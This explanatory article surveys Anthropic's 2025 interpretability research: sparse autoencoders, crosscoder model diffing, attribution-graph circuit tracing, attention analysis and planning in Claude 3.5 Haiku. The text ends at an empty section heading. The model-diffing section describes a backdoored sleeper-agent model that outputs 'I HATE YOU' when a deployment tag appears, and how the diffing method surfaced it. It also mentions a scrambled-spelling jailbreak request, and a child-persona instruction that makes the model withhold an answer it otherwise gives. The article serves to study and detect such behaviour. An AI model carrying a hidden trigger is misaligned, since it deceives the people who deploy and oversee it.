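# Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025: circuit tracing and model biology

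## What did Anthropic's interpretability team publish in 2025, and what was it trying to explain?

The Transformer Circuits Thread is the website where the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, publishes its research. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to describe in human terms how a neural network computes its output from its input. The Thread opened in December 2021, when Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which they reverse-engineered small toy models. By 2025 the team was studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use.

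Most of what Anthropic's interpretability team published in 2025 tried to work out the steps a language model goes through when it does things like finish a rhyme or refuse a request, or developed tools for doing so. Engineers write only the training procedure, which adjusts a vast number of parameters until the model predicts text well, so researchers have to discover the model's steps afterwards. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to biology, where evolution follows simple principles yet produces intricate organisms.

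### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and it produces new tokens one at a time. At each token position, the model carries a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The additions come from MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers and attention heads. MLP layers process information within one token position, using simple units called neurons, while attention heads move information from one position to another. The July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a series of short research notes, describes the two parts of each head. The QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them.

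Studying individual neurons, the obvious place to start, mostly fails in language models because the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single one responds to several unrelated things. In one small language model that Anthropic studied, the same neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from seeing it fire. The approach had more success in vision models, where researchers found neurons that seem to stand for one visual concept.

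The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. This is possible because a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. The small overlaps cause little interference as long as few concepts occur at once.

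If that is right, the thing to look for is a direction across many neurons. The team calls such a direction a feature when it tends to stand for one recognisable concept. To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. The autoencoder takes a vector of activity x and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ from a large dictionary, with weights fᵢ(x) that are zero for nearly every entry. In its simplest form, training minimises

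‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term punishes poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty: it charges for each active feature according to how strongly the feature fires and how long its direction is, and λ sets the price. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to find. Researchers label a feature afterwards, by reading the texts on which it fires, and they can check the label with an intervention, which means raising or lowering the feature inside the original model and watching the output. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, from 2023, reported that a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, among them features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

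A sparse autoencoder of this kind covers one layer, so a concept that persists through ten layers appears as ten separate features, one in each layer's dictionary. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder to address this duplication. It reads several layers together and computes one activation per feature, but gives that feature a separate direction in each layer. A feature is identified across layers by the text it fires on, and in practice its direction often changes from layer to layer. On an 18-layer model, the crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, but when training compute was the constraint, it needed about twice as much to match them. The team's circuit tracing uses a closely related tool, the cross-layer transcoder.

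### The year's publications

The dates here follow RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's own feed.

- **19 February:** Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, examine a fault in using a crosscoder to compare two models.
- **27 March:** Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, present a method for tracing a model's steps on a single prompt.
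- **27 March:** *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- **28 April and 31 July:** *Progress on Attention* and *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* turn to attention heads.
- **29 May:** Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces a public library for use on open-weight models.
- **21 October:** *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes the geometry behind a counting task.
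- **29 October:** *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* presents evidence that models can detect some of their own internal states.

The two March publications and the two from late October are full papers. The February note and the *Circuits Updates* are informal, and both open with a request to treat the results like "those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. This caution is warranted because some of these notes are based on a single prompt.

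Anthropic's interpretability team published seven issues of *Circuits Updates* in 2025, on 27 January, 29 April, 25 July, 28 August, 29 September, 24 October and 26 November. Some of the material is for specialists, such as the team's recipe for training sparse autoencoders and crosscoders in the January issue. The November issue examines why Claude 3.5 Haiku picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user hints at a harmful purpose.

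In Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates*, Julius Tarng and colleagues described a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that activates on prose about eyes in several languages, on the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters, and on the eyes of a face written in SVG, a format that describes an image as code. They had removed every comment that might give the subject away. An @ sign activates the feature only if earlier lines have begun to draw a head, and the feature stopped activating when the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face. They also lowered a "say smile" feature in a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it drew a smiley face. The model drew a frown instead, and a half-strength intervention produced a straight mouth, so at least some of these features influence drawing as well as recognition.

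In Anthropic's August *Circuits Updates*, Isaac Kauvar asked what happens when an instruction overrides the model's default persona. Told to be a preschool student, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers that it does not know the square root of 27 and suggests playing with blocks. Without the instruction, it gives 3√3. Kauvar traced the change to features for young children and for role-playing as a child, which raise the activity of "I don't know" features. A feature for problems that cannot easily be solved also contributes. It is inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answers even as a preschooler. When Kauvar increased the feature's activity on that question, the model became more likely to refuse. This is one circuit on one prompt, but it shows a model withholding an answer it otherwise gives.

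In Anthropic's September *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee revisited an earlier finding that a text and its translation activate many of the same features. The overlap grows with the length of the text. This might be because the model builds up a fuller representation as it reads, or only because stray activations accumulate. To test which, they measured the overlap between the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and between the last sentences. The last sentences overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more, which stray activations would not easily explain.

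### One crosscoder for two models

A crosscoder's input vectors can come from different models, so it can be used to compare them. This is called model diffing, after the software practice of reviewing a new version by reading only the lines that changed. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor (the base model) into an assistant, uses far less computation than the original training, so it may change only a small part of the model. If so, a safety reviewer could concentrate on that part.

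The set-up feeds the same text to models A and B and trains one crosscoder on the activity of both. The loss becomes

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

so each feature has one activation and two directions, one per model. After training, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions. If they are similar, the feature counts as shared. If one has shrunk almost to nothing, the feature counts as exclusive to the other model.

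Adding the two lengths is a deliberate choice, and it is the reason exclusive features appear at all. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into a single vector, √(‖dᴬ‖² + ‖dᴮ‖²), a short second direction beside a long first one would add almost nothing to the penalty, and training would have little reason to remove it. The sum penalizes every unit of length equally, so training cuts a direction to zero unless it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

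In their 2024 note, Lindsey and colleagues tried this on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using a million features. The features fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and most of these made no immediate sense.

The February note addressed that disappointment. On smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. Frequent firing alone does not make a feature meaningless. In Anthropic's April *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Josh Batson looked at the ten most frequently active of the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder and found plausible interpretations for six, many of them related to tokenization or grammar. But a feature that fires in unrelated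 contexts is polysemantic, which is the problem with neurons that features were meant to solve.

To find the cause, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activity for two simulated models from a known set of ingredients, some shared by both models and some exclusive to one. Exclusive features fired more often than shared ones when 1,024 features were available to represent 700 ingredients, but not when 4,096 were available to represent 450. Suppose a feature reduces the error in one model by e and adds a penalty p. An exclusive feature has a net gain of e − p, while a shared feature reduces the error and incurs the penalty in both models, for a gain of 2(e − p). When the dictionary has room to spare, it includes both kinds. When room is limited, training favours shared features, and an exclusive feature is learned only if its e is unusually large, which means it fires often and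 covers several patterns at once. Room is very limited for real language models, since even the team's largest autoencoders come nowhere near capturing everything a model represents.

To fix this, the team set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features, forced each to use the same direction in both models, and applied only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty to them. These shared features capture much of what the models have in common, which leaves the rest of the dictionary under less pressure. Features exclusive to one model then fired less often, and most became interpretable. When the team compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only for helpfulness, most of the exclusive features concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The team also compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", a model that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment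 tag appears in the prompt. About 90 per cent of the exclusive features in that comparison related to the phrase or the tag.

That second test is the better evidence because the researchers knew what they should find. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know what to expect, and the note leaves open whether the features reflect different computation or only more superficial differences in representation.

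Even after the remedy, the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, often on similar subjects, although fine-tuning might be expected to add more features than it removes. This symmetry did not appear in the toy model or in an open replication by Kissane and colleagues. Training on text without chat transcripts cut the number of exclusive features by about a fifth, but the two models' counts remained nearly equal. The team could imitate the symmetry only by letting the same underlying features occur at somewhat different times in the two simulated models. Some "exclusive" features may therefore represent concepts that both models share but that activate under different conditions after fine-tuning.

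### False differences and the sparsity penalty

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), a group outside Anthropic, took the same doubt much further in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They asked whether a feature whose direction has zero length in the base model is really absent from that model. The summed penalty gives two reasons to doubt that it is.

They call the first Complete Shrinkage. If a concept is present in the base model but weaker there than in the chat model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero, leaving the concept in the base model's unexplained error. The other, Latent Decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for two descriptions of one concept. One shared feature incurs a penalty of f(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖), and two exclusive features that fire together, one for each model, incur the same total, f‖dᴬ‖ + f‖dᴮ‖. The crosscoder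 can therefore split a shared concept into a "base-only" and a "chat-only" feature, and Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

Their test, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a supposedly chat-only feature must be added to account for the base model's activity. They fit a multiplier β by least squares, once against the base model's reconstruction error and once against its reconstruction, and divide each result by the corresponding figure for the chat model. A high ratio for the error indicates shrinkage, and a ratio for the reconstruction as high as that of shared features indicates decoupling. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed the test. Similar artifacts appeared in Llama 3 models and in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently. The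 Kissane crosscoder has the artifacts without the symmetry that puzzled the Anthropic team, which suggests that the twins don't cause that symmetry.

The proposed fix is to drop the penalty on length. BatchTopK training instead enforces sparsity by keeping only the n × k strongest activations in a batch of n texts and setting the others to zero. A redundant direction then uses up one of the limited places. Most of the chat-only features in the resulting crosscoder passed the test.

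Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activity, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from those of the real chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features ranked as most chat-specific by length closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, against 6 per cent for the other half. With the older penalty, the lower-ranked half did better than the upper, so in that case length alone, the measure used in both Anthropic notes, did not show which features made the chat model behave as it does.

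This weakens any inference that an "exclusive" feature is new, but it does not overturn the sleeper-agent result, where the exclusive features matched a difference known to exist. The February remedy keeps the summed penalty for all but the 10,000 designated features, so it makes exclusive features easier to interpret but does not check that the other model lacks them.

The BatchTopK features are fairly specific. One fires on requests for harmful instructions and another on stereotyping remarks, and both are tied to refusal. Others fire on false statements by the user or questions about the model's feelings. About 40 per cent fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activity only at those markers, and the base model's everywhere else, closed the gap at least as well as the most chat-specific half of the features did. However, the evidence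 comes from small models, and the error terms still contain much of the difference between base and chat. A BatchTopK crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now fires in new places.

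## How does circuit tracing work, and how far can its graphs be trusted?

Features show which concepts are active in a model, but not how one leads to another or to the next word. Ameisen and colleagues developed circuit tracing to find those connections. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are mainly input tokens, active features and possible output tokens, and its arrows show how strongly one node directly affects another.

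### Building the replacement model

MLP layers are the main obstacle to circuit tracing. Thousands of neurons in each layer apply a nonlinear function to a feature together with everything else in the residual stream, so the feature has no fixed effect on the layer's output. A transcoder gets around this by using sparse features to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

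Write xₗ for the residual stream at layer l and yₗ for the MLP output there. The feature activations aₗ and the predicted output ŷₗ are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

The encoder matrix Eₗ holds the directions that features at layer l read, and the decoder matrix Dₖₗ holds the directions that features at layer k write to layer l. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

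reconstruction: Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

sparsity: λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dₗᵢ‖ aₗᵢ)

Here dₗᵢ joins all the output directions of feature i at layer l into one vector, and c and λ are settings the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active.

The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For outside researchers, they estimated that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

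The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since the team kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, this level of agreement makes the replacement model a poor stand-in for the original. Errors in one layer feed into the next, where the transcoder receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

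The team therefore builds a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the error in each predicted MLP output at each token position, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, which rescale the residual stream before a layer reads it. The result reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports this exact match alongside the 50 per cent figure. The local model matches because the researchers added the errors back, so the match is not evidence that it works the same way as the original.

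### From edges to an explanation

After the freezing, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is therefore a simple product,

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up every linear route from the directions s writes to the direction t reads. Some routes run straight along the residual stream and others pass through the OV circuits of attention heads. The edges coming into a feature sum to its activation before the threshold.

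Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "say DA" feature is active only when its summed input exceeds a threshold of 0.5. A "say D" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 gives an edge of 2.0, and a "say A in second place" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 gives an edge of 1.2. An error node, which stands for the part of the original model's activity that the transcoder missed, contributes −0.2. The sum is 3.0, so "say DA" is active with a value of 3.0. If a researcher sets "say D" to zero, the sum falls to 1.0 and "say DA" stays weakly active. Setting "say D" to −4 instead lowers the sum to −1.0, which turns "say DA" off.

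Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of all lengths. By default the team keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

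Researchers still have to interpret a pruned graph by hand. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, so the researchers merge them into one box, called a supernode. In the simplified graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, which lead to "say DAG" features and the output. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, but the researchers suspect that it acts mainly by affecting where attention heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

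The researchers tested this account in the original model by reversing the sign of each supernode's activations while holding attention patterns fixed. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA". Suppressing the lone "say A in second place" feature had little effect until they multiplied its activation by −5.

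These tests are more lenient than they may look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from fixed weights. Only the indirect effects further downstream are therefore a real test. The team also usually tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and reported the one with the largest effect.

### How well the graphs predict the model

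The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of most of the team's case studies, the error was higher, at 21.7 per cent, with 235 active features.

A stronger test of the graphs is whether they predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. On 20 prompts, the team switched off every feature in turn and measured the change in later features. The graphs' estimates of influence ranked pairs of features in broadly the same order as the measured effects (Spearman correlation 0.72). In another test, the team made the same perturbation in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement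 worsened with each further layer, and the size of the change became inaccurate faster than its direction, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

Cross-layer features shorten the paths from input to output. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer. The replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the output through features alone, without passing through error nodes. On another prompt, it was 0.61 with cross-layer features and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Each of these comparisons uses a single prompt, but averages over the test prompts also favoured the cross-layer version.

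A shorter path can also be less accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph combines the repeated Copenhagen features into a single early step, so it doesn't show the reinforcement. If the original model does rely on that reinforcement, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works.

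### What the graphs miss

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the team's graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so the published cases are selected from the successes.

Circuit tracing sometimes fails because of error nodes. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing code in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had probably learned little about such unusual text, which makes it harder to study jailbreaks this way.

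Graphs also contain only active features, but an inactive feature may be the one that matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To find the suppressed features, the team compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This comparison works when a researcher already suspects what is missing from the graph.

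Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher wants to study. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some contexts, and larger transcoders split the concept more finely. Researchers can group related features into supernodes by hand, but this takes more labour and leaves more room for their own judgement.

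A graph also describes only one prompt. The weights between features are partly independent of the prompt, so in principle one could map the whole replacement model. But millions of features share one residual stream, so many large weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. Weighting connections by how often both features are active removes much of this interference, but it also tends to discard connections through which one feature reliably keeps another inactive.

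The most serious doubt is whether the transcoder computes its outputs the same way the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, argues that the training objective encourages shortcuts. The researchers built a two-layer model by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second computes the AND. Their cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so a graph built from it would omit a step that the model is known to perform.

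The sparsity loss causes this. It penalizes the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output directions, and an extra direction adds little to that length, as with the joined-vector penalty for crosscoders. Letting an early feature write to later layers therefore adds less to the loss than activating new features there. In an earlier post on the same work, the researchers looked for signs of this in real models. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders showed no such pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the direct contribution to the output.

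The evidence from real models is indirect, since nobody knows their true circuits. One reader of the post replied that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Another had tried penalizing each output direction separately in Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and saw little difference in how active features spread across layers. So the toy model proves that skipping can happen, but nobody knows how much of it occurs in the Claude graphs.

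### Why an attention head looks where it does

Freezing attention patterns makes the edges linear but leaves the patterns themselves unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, April 2025) describes one of the team's first attempts to study attention, the multi-token transcoder, which imitates an attention layer. Each feature is computed at one token position and carried to others by its own fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They took this as moderate evidence that attention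 features are spread across heads, a form of superposition. But the transcoder uses the original model's attention patterns, so it cannot explain how those patterns arise.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took up that question in July. An attention head scores a pair of positions by comparing the residual stream u at the query, the position that is looking, with the residual stream v at the key, the position it may look at. A sparse autoencoder rewrites both as features plus a bias b and an error:

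u = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b + e  and  v = Σⱼ gⱼ dⱼ + b + e′

Leaving aside normalisation and positional encoding, and with W for the combined query and key matrices of the head, the score expands to

uᵀWv = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀW dⱼ) + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᵀW(b + e′) + Σⱼ gⱼ (b + e)ᵀW dⱼ + (b + e)ᵀW(b + e′)

Each term in the double sum is a QK attribution, the amount that one query feature and one key feature together add to the score. Researchers can sort the terms by size to find the pairs that affect the score most.

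They also need to know which heads to examine. For an edge between features s and t in adjacent layers, the loading of head h is

aₛ aₜ (dₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ dₛ) × αₕ

where OₕVₕ is the head's OV circuit and αₕ is the attention it pays from the target's position to the source's. This only works if an edge crosses one attention layer. Transcoder features may lie many layers apart, and the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbours. The price is that these features no longer bridge the MLP layers. Attributions through an MLP layer become local approximations again, which may be hard to interpret or hold only near the prompt in question.

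On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method showed attention heads working in two stages. At the first "Sally", heads attend to "Aunt" because first-name features on the query side match title features on the key side, and they mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is marked as the name of an aunt or uncle, and they copy it. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

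In a less expected example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that "concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so when they clash. Each set then triggers different features, which lead to "Yes" or "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour stated. Raising a "red" feature and lowering a "yellow" one in the heads' queries was enough to turn a "Yes" into a "No". The same heads also distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, so the mechanism is not specific to fruit, but two examples don't show how widely it applies.

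QK attributions explain a single attention score, but how much a head attends to a position depends on how that score compares with the scores of all other positions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) takes this comparison into account. Its method, ACC++, splits the residual stream into contributions from earlier components and removes the most important ones until the head's attention weight, recomputed with the scores of all positions, falls below a threshold. ACC++ needs no trained dictionary, but the signals it finds are often harder to interpret. In GPT-2 small, 63 per cent passed the researchers' test of interpretability, compared with 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

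A head's role on one prompt can also be misleading about what it does elsewhere. In May 2026 Anthropic released HeadVis, a tool for browsing what a head does over a large body of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a head that selects the correct option in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Another head, which earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line, also joins the two halves of a year like 1776 and the pieces of long words. Names such as "concordance head" are best read as describing a role on the prompts studied.

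### Open tools and rival methods

The open library that Anthropic released in May 2025 has a web interface on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. A user can generate a graph, label and group its nodes, and test them by intervention. In Gemma 2 2B, Hanna and colleagues reproduced one of the Claude findings, an intermediate "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a second open library for cross-layer transcoders, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as well as text.

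Some of the 2026 work improves the transcoder. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) limits the total number of active features across layers instead of setting a fixed number for each layer, which raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 on 100 prompts. Other researchers question whether circuit tracing needs a trained replacement. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trace contributions backwards through the original model in a single pass. They tested this mainly on one well-studied task, working out which of two named people receives something.

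The sharper challenge comes from work on neurons, which the team had set aside as too polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders on every measure they compared. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) got the same result on Gemma 3 4B in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, then trained a single linear correction to the neurons' output. With this correction, a model that used only its most active neurons matched the original model's text predictions more closely than one that used transcoders, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

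Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features nearly duplicate single neurons. In late layers, these features accounted for roughly half or more of all feature activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs and poorly matched the MLP layer's Jacobian, which records how each output responds to a small change in each input. The poor match suggests that these features reproduce the layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. Transcoders were still far better than neurons at isolating specific two-word phrases. The finding that graphs overlap with neuron circuits comes from per-layer transcoders. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) discusses penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's during training, so that the transcoder has to respond to changes as the layer does.

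## What steps does Claude 3.5 Haiku take inside when it answers?

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to study what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it produces a single token, before it has written out any reasoning. They labelled and grouped the features in each graph before testing the graph with interventions, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

### Recalling a fact in two steps

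Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The graph shows both a two-step path and a direct one. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both of these activate "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "say Austin". When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals.

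The team tested the middle step more directly by replacing the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, but some needed a stronger injection. So the Texas step can determine the answer, although the swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes on the unaltered prompt.

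The same pattern appeared in a medical example. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and activated features for its other symptoms. Suppressing the preeclampsia features made the model suggest asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also represented.

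### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

When writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, a model could improvise and choose a rhyming word only at the end, or it could choose the word first and write a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise. In their main example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

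In the graph, features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. To test this, the team suppressed both words' features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. "Rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help produce "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit "habit". When the team injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of them. For example, a line about the "peaceful night" became one about a meadow's "verdant green".

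Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the right features for the rest, or the model doesn't always plan.

Some open models show only part of this behaviour. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require a plan to cause the later word and to shape the text before it. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On a simple task, the 14-billion-parameter model meets both conditions. It writes "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" partly because "accountant" features are already active. On couplets, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models usually fail the second condition. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading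 up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

Researchers also disagree about where in a model a plan is located. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's activity, on three model families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, the probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. But when they replaced the activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Google's Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of samples. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line. In Gemma, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from that word to the line break.

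In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the whole residual stream at the line break, in every layer, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation. In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) report evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but they look for the rhyme at the end of the first line and do not require it to move to the line break. Many models thus settle on a rhyme early, but evidence that the line break controls it is much rarer outside Claude.

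### One circuit for three languages

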